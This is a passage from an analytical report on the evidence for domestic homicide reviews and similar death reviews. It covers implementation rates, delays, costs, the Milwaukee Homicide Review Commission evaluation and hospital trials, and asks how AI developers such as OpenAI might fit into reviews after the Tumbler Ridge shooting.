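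Research found that some earlier child death reviews made assumptions about Black boys and gangs, and overlooked the boys' need for protection. Hulley and Young fear that the new reviews will do the same. Young Black adults were about a third of the young adults killed with sharp instruments in the year to March 2023, but only 5.3% of people aged 18 to 24 in England and Wales.

Hulley and Young conclude that the reviews' real potential lies in their "performative function" of showing that something is being done. The government put the cost of the pilot at £2.8 million and expected 36 reviews, or nearly £78,000 each. Hulley and Young urge ministers to weigh a national programme against measures with better evidence, and suggest support for young adults' housing, education and employment.

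If the government goes ahead anyway, they want it to:

1. drop the requirement that agencies already know the victim or perpetrator;
2. appoint diverse panels that understand young adulthood, ethnicity and serious violence;
3. place a legal duty on local agencies to carry out and monitor recommendations, and pay for the work;
4. record the age, sex and ethnicity of the people in each case;
5. put all findings in a public national database.

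The third item is close to what Jacobs wants for DHRs. Jacobs treats poor follow-up as a fault to fix, but Hulley and Young also treat it as a reason to spend the money on something else.

Hulley and Young do not discuss AI developers, but two of their worries readily apply to them. A company that investigated only the deaths where its filters had flagged the user would be choosing cases by prior contact, as the pilot did, and would learn nothing about the users its filters missed. Joining a review panel could also let a company look concerned with little effort.

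James Rowlands, a sociologist at Durham University, is more sympathetic to reviews and has studied DHRs in more depth. In *Constructing Fatality Review* (2021), he analysed 12 government policy documents from 2002 to 2011, before DHRs became routine. He found that the documents presented the reviews as a "taken-for-granted good", and cooperation between agencies as desirable, possible and free of difficulty. They used the number of people killed to justify action but included almost nothing about any victim's life, and the only case they named was that of the Pembertons. For several years, the only purpose they gave DHRs was to reduce the homicide rate. On this reading, the government promised that reviews would prevent deaths before it had any experience of running them.

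Rowlands then looked at reviews in practice in *Illuminating the past to make the future safer?* (2023), using interviews, published reports and a survey. He argues that a DHR can do justice to a victim's experience and produce knowledge that leads to change. But he also found tensions in how people set up and run reviews, and calls the process potentially "perilous". It can harm learning, the people who take part, and the report's account of the victim's death. Harm to that account would matter a great deal if a panel had a victim's private conversations with a chatbot, because she could not correct how the panel interpreted them.

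Rowlands wants to keep DHRs but reform them. In their response to the Home Office's consultation on the 2024 draft guidance, Rowlands, Cook and Dangar (2024) ask the department to apply "the spirit and practice of review" to itself by examining its oversight of DHRs since 2011. They also want panels to look beyond individual decisions to relationships, communities and society as a whole. They would let local partnerships review some deaths outside the legal definition of a personal connection, such as killings by someone the victim was only dating. In these respects Rowlands is closer to Jacobs than to Hulley and Young. He is guarded about results, saying in Durham University's *New book explores domestic abuse-related deaths and how to bring change* (2025) that he hopes his 2025 book will improve responses to abuse and, "perhaps, help prevent future deaths".

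### Accountability has to come first

The families suing OpenAI want some of the same things Mullane's family wanted. According to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting*, lawyers for the family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived with a catastrophic brain injury, said the family was suing "to learn the whole truth" about how and why the shooting happened, impose accountability, obtain redress, and prevent another attack. A death review also aims to find out the truth and prevent a repetition, but it cannot award a family anything or make a private company produce its records.

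The size of a possible penalty also matters to these families. Several sued in California, partly because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. Narcity's *Tumbler Ridge families sue Altman and OpenAI* reported that, according to their law firm, the largest punitive award in Canadian history was $1.5 million. An award of that size would have little effect on a company like OpenAI.

The government of British Columbia gives similar reasons. In a February 2026 statement from the B.C. government, Premier David Eby said that police were seeking orders to preserve evidence held by AI companies and social media platforms, and promised to use "all powers of government" to help them investigate. When the B.C. government (2026) announced in July that it had hired lawyers, Attorney General Niki Sharma argued that the state has a duty to act when there are serious concerns about missed opportunities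 to prevent harm. She added that companies and their leaders must not escape scrutiny where public safety is at risk.

The province filed its suit against OpenAI in California on 21 September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that the province asserts "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting. The province cites its earlier cases against tobacco, opioid and vaping companies, which it brought so that the public would not have to pay for corporate wrongdoing. In this case, the costs include a new school for Tumbler Ridge. Sharma has also proposed changes to Canada's Criminal Code to create a "pathway to human accountability for AI's actions", according to *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting* (Omid, 2026).

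People who hold this view distrust any process that a company can leave when it likes. Eby blamed a new round of lawsuits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, said in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) that cases like Tumbler Ridge expose the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves. A court can overrule a company's objections, and Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports a case in which one did.

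This conflicts with the thinking behind DHRs. *Negotiating organisational blame to foster learning* (Haines-Delmont, Bracewell and Chantler, 2022) describes the introduction of DHRs as a shift away from a "blame and culprit-centred" legal process. A supporter of the lawsuits could reply that AI companies, unlike public agencies, do not answer to voters or ministers.

Mullane sees value in both criminal accountability and inquest findings. At an April 2026 meeting about suicides that follow domestic abuse, he called the lack of criminal accountability for many suspects "a public protection issue", according to a note published by his charity, AAFDA. *Georgia Barter’s inquest concludes in finding of unlawful killing*, from Garden Court North Chambers, records that he also welcomed the inquest's finding that domestic abuse had led to Barter's unlawful killing as "some justice" for her family.

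### Developers should mend their own procedures

OpenAI set out a different approach 16 days after the shooting. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, to explain why staff had banned the perpetrator's account in 2025 without telling the police. She proposed that the company keep improving its own rules for law enforcement referrals, with help from outside experts and in dialogue with governments.

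One argument for this view is that it is hard to decide when to refer a user to the police. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, often for private matters, and very few of them are planning violence. O'Leary describes referrals as "complex, challenging decisions" that have to balance users' privacy against public safety. If OpenAI reports too readily, it will send police to the homes of people who were writing fiction or venting anger, and may discourage others from talking about their distress. Specialists in mental health, behaviour and policing probably know more about judging such risks than a court or a local review panel does.

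A company can also act quickly. O'Leary writes that OpenAI had begun working with these experts several months earlier and had already loosened its criteria, so that a user no longer had to discuss a target, a method and a time for staff to treat the danger as imminent. She says the company would refer the same account under the new rules. A company can apply a change like this to every user at once, whereas a DHR takes years and its recommendations go mostly to local agencies.

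O'Leary also offered direct contacts for Canadian police and regular checks on the thresholds in the company's automated filters. She proposed that government, local groups and other AI companies work out best practices together. This would involve outsiders in decisions about future cases, but the letter offers them no role in establishing what went wrong in this one and no independent examination of the company's original decision.

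The Canadian authorities were not satisfied. Solomon said federal officials had expressed "disappointment" at the meeting before the letter, according to iNFOnews' *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting*. In a September 2026 statement from the B.C. government, Sharma said OpenAI had yet to match its commitments with meaningful action for the people most affected. Sharma mainly objected to the treatment of survivors and families, whom better referral rules would do little to help.

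### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about values. A family that wants redress will not accept a learning exercise as a substitute, however good it is. But much of the disagreement depends on facts.

Jacobs agrees with Hulley and Young that agencies leave many recommendations undone. They disagree about whether this is worth trying to fix, so it matters how often agencies act on recommendations and whether they do so more often when someone is checking. Even a recommendation that an agency carries out in full may not save anyone, so whether reviews reduce deaths is a separate question.

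The views also differ over the value of a developer's records in cases involving AI. British Columbia's claim about a single telephone call assumes that OpenAI knew something decisive that the police did not. Lilly asks whether public services had their own chances to intervene. What could a panel learn from the company that it could not learn from doctors, police and relatives? If it could learn a great deal, can anyone other than a court make the company hand over that information?

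## Whether review recommendations are carried out

The Domestic Abuse Commissioner ran a pilot in 2024 to test national tracking of DHR recommendations, in which 21 areas were to report on every recommendation from their recent reviews. Community safety partnerships led the work in 11 areas. Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee police forces, led it in the other ten, one of which withdrew for lack of capacity. The reports covered 76 reviews with 1,129 recommendations, which local action plans had divided into 1,815 actions.

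### What the pilot areas reported

Areas gave each recommendation one of four ratings. "Fully implemented" meant that agencies had completed all the actions. "Partly implemented" meant that they had completed most of them and expected to finish the others within six months or by the deadline in the plan. "Somewhat implemented" meant that they had completed some and expected to finish most of the rest within a year or by the deadline.

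| Local area's rating | Recommendations | Share of the 975 with a rating | Share of all 1,129 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 671 | 69% | 59% |
| Partly implemented | 158 | 16% | 14% |
| Somewhat implemented | 58 | 6% | 5% |
| Not yet implemented | 88 | 9% | 8% |
| No rating given | 154 | – | 14% |

Agencies had fully carried out 69% of the recommendations that had a rating. Another 154 had no rating. The share of all recommendations carried out is 59% if none of those 154 were completed, and 73% if all of them were. The Commissioner's office suspects that areas left the rating blank because they lacked the staff to monitor progress. A partnership that has lost track of a recommendation has probably not been pressing anyone to act on it, so the true figure is probably nearer 59% than 73%.

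Jacobs also reports that areas rated 85% of recommendations as fully or partly implemented. This figure leaves out the blanks too, and includes 158 recommendations on which agencies still had work to do.

All these ratings are self-assessments, and there are several reasons to think they are generous. The areas had volunteered for the pilot. Community safety partnerships supplied the data in every area, and a quarter of the recommendations were for the partnerships themselves. Partnerships told Jacobs they did not think it was their job to judge how well another agency had carried out a recommendation. Because they were looking back at old action plans, they were also less likely to ask each agency for its view. Jacobs's office did not have the staff to check the returns in detail.

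Areas also rated the quality of the work as Gold, Silver or Bronze. Gold meant strong evidence of change, such as better outcomes for survivors, although an area did not have to meet every criterion. An area could award Bronze if staff had received a briefing or one-off training session. Of the 671 fully implemented recommendations, 279 were rated Gold, 227 Silver and 115 Bronze, and the other 50 had a lower rating or none. Areas therefore claimed both full implementation and strong evidence of change for only about a quarter of all 1,129 recommendations.

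The evidence behind the ratings varied. One area reported that referrals to the scheme for disclosing a partner's violent history had risen by 40% in the year to November 2020, which it took as a sign of greater awareness. That year included the first Covid lockdown, so the review may have had little to do with the rise. Another partnership agreed with its police force that supervision of domestic abuse cases had improved, but withheld a Gold rating because nobody had done an audit.

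About three quarters of the areas thought they were implementing reviews well or very well. When Jacobs's office asked what was working well locally, 19 areas mentioned a desire to learn from deaths and prevent more, but only five mentioned evidence of significant change.

### Why some actions stopped

Areas reported that agencies had completed 1,288 of the 1,815 actions (71%), were working on 271, and had not started 83. Areas marked another 72 as incomplete and 21 as abandoned, and left 80 blank.

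The labels "abandoned" and "incomplete" are misleading. Under the pilot's guidance, "abandoned" meant that an action was no longer needed, for instance because another step had achieved the same result. "Incomplete" meant that the partnership could not find out what anyone had done. Yet areas gave lack of staff or money as a reason for both, so some evidently used the words in their everyday sense. The 21 abandoned actions may therefore include some that were still needed as well as some that were not.

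In one area, a review had recommended that the probation service bring back daily meetings with prosecutors and court staff. The agencies abandoned the plan because they were short of staff, although they still met informally when they could. In another area, several agencies were supposed to audit their training to make sure it covered the lessons of the case. They lacked the capacity to cover every topic, so they chose some and marked the action incomplete.

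Other actions needed powers that local agencies didn't have. One review recommended that GPs' computers prompt them to ask about domestic abuse whenever a patient reported anxiety or depression. The prompt worked in some practices but not others, and nobody locally could fix the software, so safeguarding leads told GPs to ask the question anyway. Another review recommended that police and probation agree a way of checking on perpetrators who lived in Scotland. The agencies concluded that no single police force or probation area could arrange this, and passed it to national level.

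### Recommendations to national government

Jacobs's office also asked government departments and other national bodies about 110 recommendations from reviews dated 2015 to 2021. According to their replies, 24% were complete, 35% were in progress, 14% were incomplete, and the bodies had decided against 10%. There was no information on the remaining 18%.

Press reports have said that about half of these recommendations were not acted on and a quarter were fully implemented. The figure of a quarter matches the report, but the figure of a half does not appear in it. The incomplete, rejected and missing recommendations add up to 42%. The nearest figure to a half is 56%, which is the share of cases in which the national body had not known about the recommendation or could not confirm that it had. No national body could confirm that it had told the local partnership what had happened to the recommendation.

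Hulley and Young complain that agencies often fail to act, and the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Offensive Weapons Homicide Reviews are unlikely to save young adult lives* repeats the complaint. It fits the national record better than the local one, but the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. National recommendations tend to ask for more, such as a change in the law. The departments were also often describing work they had done for other reasons, and in a quarter of cases they said the change was already under way when the panel recommended it. Even 24% may therefore overstate how much the reviews influenced them.

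The Domestic Abuse Commissioner published the departments' replies in an appendix, and they vary a great deal. The clearest success came from the review of the death of a woman referred to as Salma. The review panel asked the housing ministry for guidance on warning housing providers about safeguarding concerns before a tenancy begins. In January 2022 the ministry added this to its statutory guidance and told councils to read the review.

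A different panel wanted assurance that someone was checking whether programmes for domestic abusers worked. The Ministry of Justice replied by listing the five programmes on offer, but said nothing about their results. It did give reasons for rejecting a proposal that prisons offer such programmes to people awaiting trial. It argued that staff could not assess these prisoners' risk without assuming guilt, and that people who drop out of programmes reoffend more than similar people who never started one.

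One recommendation, made in 2015, was that parents who educate their children at home should register with the council. The education department pointed to a bill it had introduced in December 2024, more than nine years later.

The main problem seems to have been that recommendations did not reach the right people. Local partnerships often sent them to the Home Office by default, and its DHR team did not always pass them on. Jacobs found two that should have gone to the business department, which felt unable to respond because it had never heard of them and so much time had passed. A recommendation to an AI developer could easily fail to reach the right people too, because the panel would be writing to a company, possibly in another country, with no named contact for reviews and no habit of answering them.

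### Delay and cost

In the pilot areas, an average of 37 months passed between a death and the publication of the review. The guidance then in force allowed six months from the decision to hold a review to the finished report, but panels almost never met this target. The longest stage, from the first panel meeting to sending the report to the Home Office, took 18 months on average and ranged from two to 55 months. Another five months passed, on average, between Home Office approval and publication.

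Some causes of delay, such as a murder trial, are hard to avoid. Others are shortages of people to chair reviews, of staff to write IMRs, and of time on the Home Office board that checks reports. Agencies can start making changes before publication, and many areas now hold rapid reviews to encourage this. But some recommendations are out of date when they arrive. When Jacobs's office sorted the pilot recommendations by agency, 47 were for clinical commissioning groups, the local health bodies that the NHS replaced in July 2022.

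The direct cost of a DHR is modest, at about £10,000 on average according to Jacobs and the Local Government Association, which represents councils. Councils that answered their survey spent £1 million in total on DHRs in 2022/23, 45% more than the year before, and about three quarters of it went on review chairs. In addition, 51 councils estimated that running reviews and following them up took the equivalent of 82 full-time staff, which Jacobs's office costed at £2.4 million a year. Neither figure includes the time that police, doctors and charities spend writing IMRs and sitting on panels.

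Jacobs compares these sums with the estimated £2.9 million cost to society of a domestic homicide. By that estimate, preventing one death would save as much as 290 reviews cost at £10,000 each, but the comparison is useful only if reviews prevent deaths.

### The government's response

Jacobs asked for three things in July 2025, and the Home Office replied in May 2026. It partially accepted the first, a national system for overseeing recommendations, and promised to fund a digital platform for recording and monitoring recommendations. It accepted the second, that national government should deal better with recommendations addressed to it. It rejected the third, dedicated money for local areas to carry out reviews, saying that councils already receive funding through their general settlement.

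The partial acceptance left out much of what Jacobs wanted. She had proposed that her own office run the system, at a cost of £1.45 million in the first year and £550,000 a year after that. Most of the annual cost was for seven staff, who would test local areas' ratings and help those that were struggling. The Home Office described the platform as its own and said it would work closely with her, but did not commit to the staff. A platform would make missing entries easier to spot, but if nobody checks the entries, it will just be a faster way to collect the same self-assessments as the pilot. The Home Office also had the most national recommendations to answer, 31% of the total, so it would be recording its own performance.

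The changes to how national recommendations are handled are more concrete. A Home Office team now logs each one, sends it to the right department and monitors progress, before publication where possible. Ministers on the government's board for violence against women and girls will see all of them. This should fix the problem of departments not knowing about recommendations, but it does not oblige departments to agree with them.

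Jacobs welcomed the platform but complained that the government had given no budget or timetable for it. The same day, she reported in the Domestic Abuse Commissioner's statement *Lack of funding to learn from domestic abuse related deaths “deeply concerning”* that councils had warned they would struggle to carry out reviews in future. She feared that areas would start deciding whether to review a death according to what they could afford. The new statutory guidance followed in September. The Home Office had promised that it would come with templates and checklists to save time, but these will not cover the cost of hiring someone to chair a review.

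### A newer review with the same difficulties

The pilot of offensive weapons homicide reviews was a chance to avoid these problems from the start, with trained chairs, a 12-month target and a national board to follow up recommendations. Two reports describe how it went. Ecorys' *Offensive Weapons Homicide Review (OWHR) Pilot Evaluation* (2026) draws on interviews, a survey and data from every pilot area. Ecorys, a research company, gave it to the Home Office in February 2025, but it did not come out until June 2026. The Offensive Weapons Homicide Review Oversight Board's *End of pilot report* (2026) covers events up to December 2025.

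Twenty-six killings in 2023 qualified for a review, while the government had budgeted for 36. Thirteen were in London, 11 in the West Midlands and two in South Wales. The areas were supposed to start each review within five days of notifying the Home Office that a killing qualified, but took 57 days on average. By December 2025, the Oversight Board had received only 15 finished reports, and nine of them were public. Most had taken well over 12 months. The Home Office has since published *Report 12*, on a case in the West Midlands.

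The Board blamed most of the delay on long criminal proceedings, but also noted that some reports had waited unusually long for local approval without explanation. In one London borough, for example, each report needed approval from a partnership that met only four times a year.

Police, councils and local health bodies mostly cooperated, which Ecorys attributes partly to their experience of other reviews. Agencies that knew less about the process were harder to deal with. Chairs struggled to get answers from the immigration service, which one interviewee called "labyrinthine", and probation was also slow. Some doctors hesitated to release patients' records until lawyers confirmed that they had to. Councils outside the pilot areas did not always see why they should help, even when the victim or perpetrator had lived there. Of the 36 people who answered Ecorys' survey, 44% said it was very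 or extremely challenging to get all the information they needed. Many of these public bodies had a legal duty to respond. An AI developer would have no such duty and less experience of reviews than any of them.

Nobody knows what the reviews cost, because Ecorys got figures from only two places. The West Midlands reported £11,132 per review, which was the Home Office's advance estimate. The London borough of Lambeth reported £30,418, excluding health staff time. The chair's fee made up less than a third of that, and most of the rest was council staff time. Lambeth estimated 815 hours of work per review and the West Midlands 15, so the two were presumably counting different things. Still, Lambeth's figure suggests that the £10,000 average for a DHR may leave out much of the cost.

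The Offensive Weapons Homicide Review Oversight Board thought most of the reports were good and their recommendations useful. Its main criticism was the reports' length, which ranged from 20 to 80 pages. Many of the long ones made broad, unfocused recommendations. The Board preferred recommendations that followed directly from the analysis, targeted a system and came with a clear action plan.

The pilot produced almost no evidence on whether anyone carried out the recommendations. When Ecorys finished its research, no recommendations had been formally sent to agencies. The Board was supposed to check progress every quarter, but could not because areas sent in their action plans late or in different forms. One person told Ecorys: "My worry is that nobody will come back in three years' time". In the survey, 78% agreed that the reviews were producing useful insights, but only half thought the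 recommendations would help to prevent killings.

The government had not announced a national rollout when the Board wrote in March 2026, and Ecorys also treats it as only a possibility. The Board and Ecorys both recommend a shorter form of review for simpler cases, and the West Midlands has begun using one for killings since the pilot. The police and the community safety partnership write these reviews without an independent chair or the family's involvement, and do not publish them. This saves time and money but removes two of the main checks on an agency's account of itself.

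### Why the same recommendations keep coming back

Researchers who have compared many DHRs find similar recommendations in them. The Homicide Abuse Learning Together project (HALT), led from Manchester Metropolitan University, studied 302 reviews. In four reports for the Domestic Abuse Commissioner, it found repeated calls for staff to ask more questions, more training, better assessment of risk and of carers' needs, more attention to equality and diversity, and better recording and sharing of information. According to Jacobs, Home Office analyses also found consistent themes.

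In the pilot data, Jacobs's office counted 170 recommendations for training on domestic abuse, 122 for better communication between agencies, 99 for better risk assessments and 96 for better records. Only 22 were for monitoring whether training worked, so a later panel may well find the same failure, such as nobody asking the victim about abuse, and recommend training again.

Jacobs thinks the repetition "strongly indicates" that areas are not adopting the lessons or sharing them with one another. There is evidence of poor sharing, since partnerships had no easy way to find out what reviews elsewhere had recommended until the Home Office opened its online library in 2023. The library still does not show what anyone did about those recommendations.

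But repeated recommendations are weaker evidence of a failure to learn than they first appear. If reviews in Leeds and Cornwall both recommend better risk assessment, and both areas then improve, the recommendation appears twice even though both areas have learned. The long delays also mean that reports describe services as they were years before publication. Dawn's review, published in August 2024, criticised a GP appointment in September 2018. Even if the surgery had completely changed its practice in 2020, the review would still have counted as another case of a GP not asking about abuse.

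The review method also makes repeated findings and recommendations more likely. Panels work mainly from written records and meetings between agencies, so they are bound to notice gaps in those records and poor communication. They see only cases that ended in a death, and in almost any long case someone will have failed to pass on information. Panels also have to recommend something the participating agencies can do, and training is cheap and uncontroversial.

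Local agencies cannot fix some of the repeated problems. A partnership cannot rewrite the software that GPs use, hire more probation officers or decide how courts share data. In 2025 the government also told the boards that plan local health services, which were then responsible for 177 of the actions in the pilot, to halve their running costs. When panels keep making recommendations to local agencies about problems that only national bodies can fix, the failure to learn is mostly at national level, where until recently nobody counted the recommendations.

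Many of the repeated recommendations fit neither explanation, because the right rule already exists and staff do not follow it. One panel asked whether prisons needed more guidance on checking probation and health records when a prisoner arrives. The Ministry of Justice replied that its instructions were clear but practice was "not uniformly in line with them". In Dawn's case, too, the health board already had a policy of asking about abuse. A review of the killing of Michael, a 19-year-old in Harrow, found that agencies had treated his lack of engagement as a reason to close his case. One area in the pilot explained that staff work "at pace under considerable demands", and that good policies and training do not guarantee that staff will work differently. The systems approach is better suited to problems like this than another policy or course.

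Telling these explanations apart would require checking whether the same agency received the same recommendation again, about events after it claimed to have acted on the first. The published pilot analysis counts themes across all areas together, so it cannot be used to check this. An AI developer would be much easier to check, because one company controls its product and its rules for referring users to the police in every area. If several reviews found the same fault in one company's procedures, and the later deaths came after it said it had fixed the fault, the company could not blame another area or a lack of national powers.

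## Whether reviews prevent deaths

Nobody has shown that domestic homicide reviews reduce domestic homicide. *Domestic Homicide Review Committees' Recommendations and Impacts* (Jones, Bracewell and colleagues, 2022) reports a search for research on such reviews in any country, published between 2001 and August 2019. Eleven studies met the search criteria. They contained little evidence on whether agencies carried out the reviews' recommendations, and no evidence that the reviews had changed the number of deaths.

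These studies could hardly have detected such a change. Researchers read review reports and annual summaries, surveyed people who took part in reviews, or reflected on their own experience. None of those methods shows whether fewer people died than would have died without reviews. Jones and colleagues also left out government reports and other work published outside journals, which they had found to be mostly about individual cases.

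*Findings from a Systematic Review of DVFR/DHRs' Processes and Recommendations*, a briefing paper by Jones, Bracewell and colleagues, puts the result more bluntly: "There is no evidence that DHRs/DVFRs reduce domestic homicide." The briefing suggests that the evidence may be missing because too few people monitor what happens to recommendations. The statement does not mean that researchers tested reviews and found them useless.

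Bugeja, Dawson and colleagues (2015) reached a similar conclusion in an earlier international comparison, *Domestic/family violence death reviews*. They identified 71 jurisdictions that had set up reviews and examined 25 of them. Only about a third of the reviews examined reported any change in services as a result, according to a Scottish Government evidence briefing, and only seven had a specific way to track what agencies did. These counts are rough because the study relied on Google searches and on what review teams chose to publish.

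Newer research has not settled whether reviews prevent deaths. A later Scottish Government working paper still found little evidence that reviews change systems or improve practice. Buxton-Namisnyk (2024), in *The contribution of domestic and family violence death reviews in Australia*, noted that there was little research even on whether agencies implement recommendations, which is easier to study than any effect on deaths.

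### The Milwaukee Homicide Review Commission

The main evidence on the other side comes from Milwaukee, Wisconsin, where homicides rose from 88 in 2004 to 122 in 2005. The city set up a commission to review killings of all kinds. *Developing the Capacity to Understand and Prevent Homicide* (Azrael, Braga and O'Brien, 2013) compared the police districts that had reviews with those that did not.

The commission worked much faster than a DHR panel. Every month, police officers, prosecutors, probation officers, schools, the housing authority and federal agencies met to discuss the previous month's homicides, including unsolved ones. They received a list of cases two weeks before each meeting so they could check their own records. A homicide lieutenant led the meeting and asked each agency in turn what it knew. Health, social service and community groups discussed the closed cases at a second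 meeting, and twice a year staff presented the general pattern to residents.

A committee of senior officials also met monthly to approve recommendations and check their progress. The more than 100 recommendations ranged from sharing lists of released juveniles to changing how the police dealt with violent taverns. Between January and May 2006, seven of the city's 38 homicides took place in or around taverns. Each police district already had a "tavern car", but it visited good and bad taverns alike and often had to answer emergency calls instead. In June 2006, the police chief ordered a change, and teams of about 20 officers began visiting the worst taverns on Friday and Saturday nights. They arrested people with outstanding warrants and seized guns and drugs.

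The evaluators put one of the city's seven districts, which had no homicides, in the control group. They matched the other six into three pairs, using homicides, shootings, population and the judgement of senior police officers. They then randomly picked one district from each pair to have reviews.

The evaluators modelled the monthly number of homicides separately for the control and intervention districts. They used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of rare events, for the control districts, and a related method for the intervention districts, where the counts varied more. Both models adjusted for the time of year, long-term trends, population and the violent crime rate, and estimated how much homicides changed after the commission's measures began in August 2005.

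| | Intervention districts | Control districts |
|---|---|---|
| Homicides a month, January 1999 to July 2005 | 3.95 | 5.51 |
| Homicides a month, August 2005 to December 2006 | 2.82 | 5.82 |
| Simple change | −28.6% | +5.6% |
| Change after adjustment | −52% | −9.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for the adjusted change | −77% to −1% | −48% to +57% |

The 52% fall was statistically significant and the 9.2% fall was not. Some summaries give the wrong dates for this result. *The Milwaukee Homicide Review Commission* (Whitaker, 2022), a report for Detroit's city council, dates it to 2005 to 2007, when the evaluators were observing the commission's work. But the homicide figures stop in December 2006, because one of the control districts joined the scheme the following month.

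### How strong the Milwaukee result is

The adjusted fall is nearly twice the simple one because it is measured from a higher baseline. The model's fitted curve bends upwards in the later years, so the model projected that homicides would keep rising, and the 52% is a fall from that projection. The simple fall is from the earlier average, at which the intervention districts would have had 67 homicides in 17 months instead of about 48.

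A significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in the other do not prove that the two groups differed. Azrael and colleagues did not test the difference directly, but a rough calculation from their published figures puts the two adjusted estimates about 1.4 standard errors apart. A standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance, and researchers usually want a gap of about two before they call a difference significant. The counts without adjustment for trends give a gap of just over two. The evidence that the reviewed districts did better is therefore suggestive and depends on the model.

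Random selection helps less than it would in a large trial, because three pairs of districts can be allocated in only eight ways. Even if the reviews had no effect, the allocation that made them look most effective would come up one time in eight. The two groups also differed in racial composition, with the intervention districts 67% white and 17% Black and the control districts 38% white and 57% Black. Azrael and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few districts for a standard experimental analysis and that their results cannot demonstrate causation.

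The evaluation was not fully independent either. Mallory O'Brien, one of its three authors, worked with the commission every day as the on-site evaluator. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention programmes, lists her as the commission's founding director. The site rates the commission "Effective", its top category, based on this one study.

### What carries over to domestic homicide

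The study measured the combined effect of the reviews and everything the city did because of them, including a large amount of extra policing. Of the 94 taverns that police targeted between July 2006 and April 2007, 79 were in the intervention districts. If homicides fell because of this policing, a review that produced only a report would not have had the same effect. The evaluators did not collect the data needed to separate the effects of the different measures.

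Some of the best-known measures also came too late to explain the result. The city attorney's stronger action against landlords of nuisance properties began in August 2007, and the campaign that closed seven taverns began that November, both after the period covered by the homicide figures. The weekend tavern visits took place during only about the last six of the 17 months.

Milwaukee's killings suited this method because so many of them were alike. More than 60% arose from arguments and almost 80% involved guns. Probation and parole officers were already supervising 26% of the suspects, so agencies knew where to find many of the people most likely to kill. Members of the commission could spot a pattern within months, and the people who could act on it attended its meetings.

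A DHR panel usually examines one death, and its report takes years to appear. Many domestic killings happen at home, where police patrols are of little use. The commission began reviewing domestic homicides only in August 2006, and it reviewed them in separate meetings because domestic violence and child protection groups were worried about confidentiality. The study therefore contains almost nothing on whether reviews prevent domestic homicides.

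One finding does carry over well. Some of the commission's recommendations were meant for the whole city, but Azrael and colleagues found that agencies carried them out mostly in the districts where the committees were checking. Managers in other districts had the same instructions, but nobody checked whether they followed them. This supports Jacobs's argument for national oversight better than it supports the reviews themselves.

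### What happened to the commission

The city extended the reviews to all districts in 2008, and other cities copied parts of the model, though Whitaker found none that adopted all of it. In 2014, the police and other agencies began to cut the staff and data they gave the commission. According to Urban Milwaukee, O'Brien lost her office in police headquarters in 2015 and her live access to police data soon afterwards. Edward Flynn, the police chief, had built up the department's own crime analysis and saw less value in the commission. Police officials stopped coming to its monthly meetings.

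Some of the trouble came from the reviews themselves, because an important finding can make agencies less willing to cooperate. After several children died, the commission found that the local child welfare bureau had missed chances to remove them from their homes, partly because of poor records. The bureau did not treat this as urgent, so the commission's staff took the matter to the state. Whitaker reports that the bureau disputed the finding, and that it and other agencies then became reluctant to share information.

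The commission published its last annual report in 2017 and then mainly ran an online data dashboard from the Medical College of Wisconsin. It regained access to police data under a later police chief. Milwaukee had a record 193 homicides in 2020, about twice as many as the year before, but many American cities were violent during that pandemic year. The earlier rise is also hard to interpret, because homicides were already climbing in the summer when O'Brien had to leave her office. Whitaker quotes critics who complained that the commission took credit when killings fell and said it could do nothing when they rose. Neither claim can be checked, because there were no control districts for comparison.

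### Better trials in hospitals

Hospitals have tested death reviews more rigorously. Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, looked for controlled studies of death reviews for mothers, babies and young children. Its *Reviewing deaths to prevent mothers and children from dying in the future* covers research up to January 2019 and includes two trials that randomly assigned whole hospitals or maternity units.

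The larger effect on deaths came from West Africa, where many women were dying in childbirth. Senior doctors and midwives took a course in obstetric care that included a day on how to review maternal deaths. They then held monthly review meetings at their own hospitals, with visits from an outside expert. Across 191,167 deliveries, a mother's odds of dying in hospital were 15% lower than in the comparison hospitals (confidence interval 2% to 27%). Fewer babies also died in their first 24 hours.

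The French trial took place in maternity units where few babies died. Staff received a briefing on national guidelines and held meetings about babies who had died or become seriously ill. The meetings may have made little or no difference to deaths, but a baby's odds of illness linked to poor care fell by 38%, with a wide interval of 5% to 60%.

Both trials tested death reviews alongside other measures, as Milwaukee did, and according to the Cochrane review, death reviews alone may not achieve the West African result. Other research on deaths around birth has mixed results. *Prospective study to explore changes in quality of care and perinatal outcomes*, a study of hospitals in Uganda, cites a meta-analysis that found 30% fewer deaths with such reviews in poorer settings. It also cites a South African study of 54 health facilities that introduced reviews, in which deaths fell at 30% of the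 facilities and rose at 35%.

Maternity wards are well suited to this kind of learning because staff who discuss a fatal haemorrhage will probably treat another haemorrhage the next month, and they can change their own practice without waiting for another agency. But a GP practice that has had one patient killed by a partner may not see another such death for a generation.

Cochrane found no controlled studies of child death reviews, the kind of review closest to safeguarding reviews. For *Shared principles, local practice*, Tosyali, Young and Garstang (2026) surveyed professionals in 13 countries that have child death reviews. All the programmes aimed to prevent deaths, but the researchers concluded that the features that help to do so still need to be established. In England, the share of child deaths in which reviewers identified something that could have been changed rose from 31% in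 2020 to 48% in 2025, after reviewers began examining every death in detail. The rise may be due to more thorough reviewing, and it does not show that more children survived.

Tosyali and colleagues do give an example of pooled reviews leading to action beyond local agencies. Australian reviews of sudden infant deaths identified hazards in products sold for babies to sleep in, and the findings contributed to mandatory national safety standards. A change to a product reaches every family that buys it, even if nurses and social workers don't remember what the reviews found.

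### Why an effect on domestic homicide is hard to detect

Domestic homicides are rare enough that random variation can hide a real improvement. Suppose 108 people a year die in domestic homicides in a country, and reviews then cut the number by a fifth, to 86. Those 22 fewer deaths a year would be an excellent result for any prevention policy.

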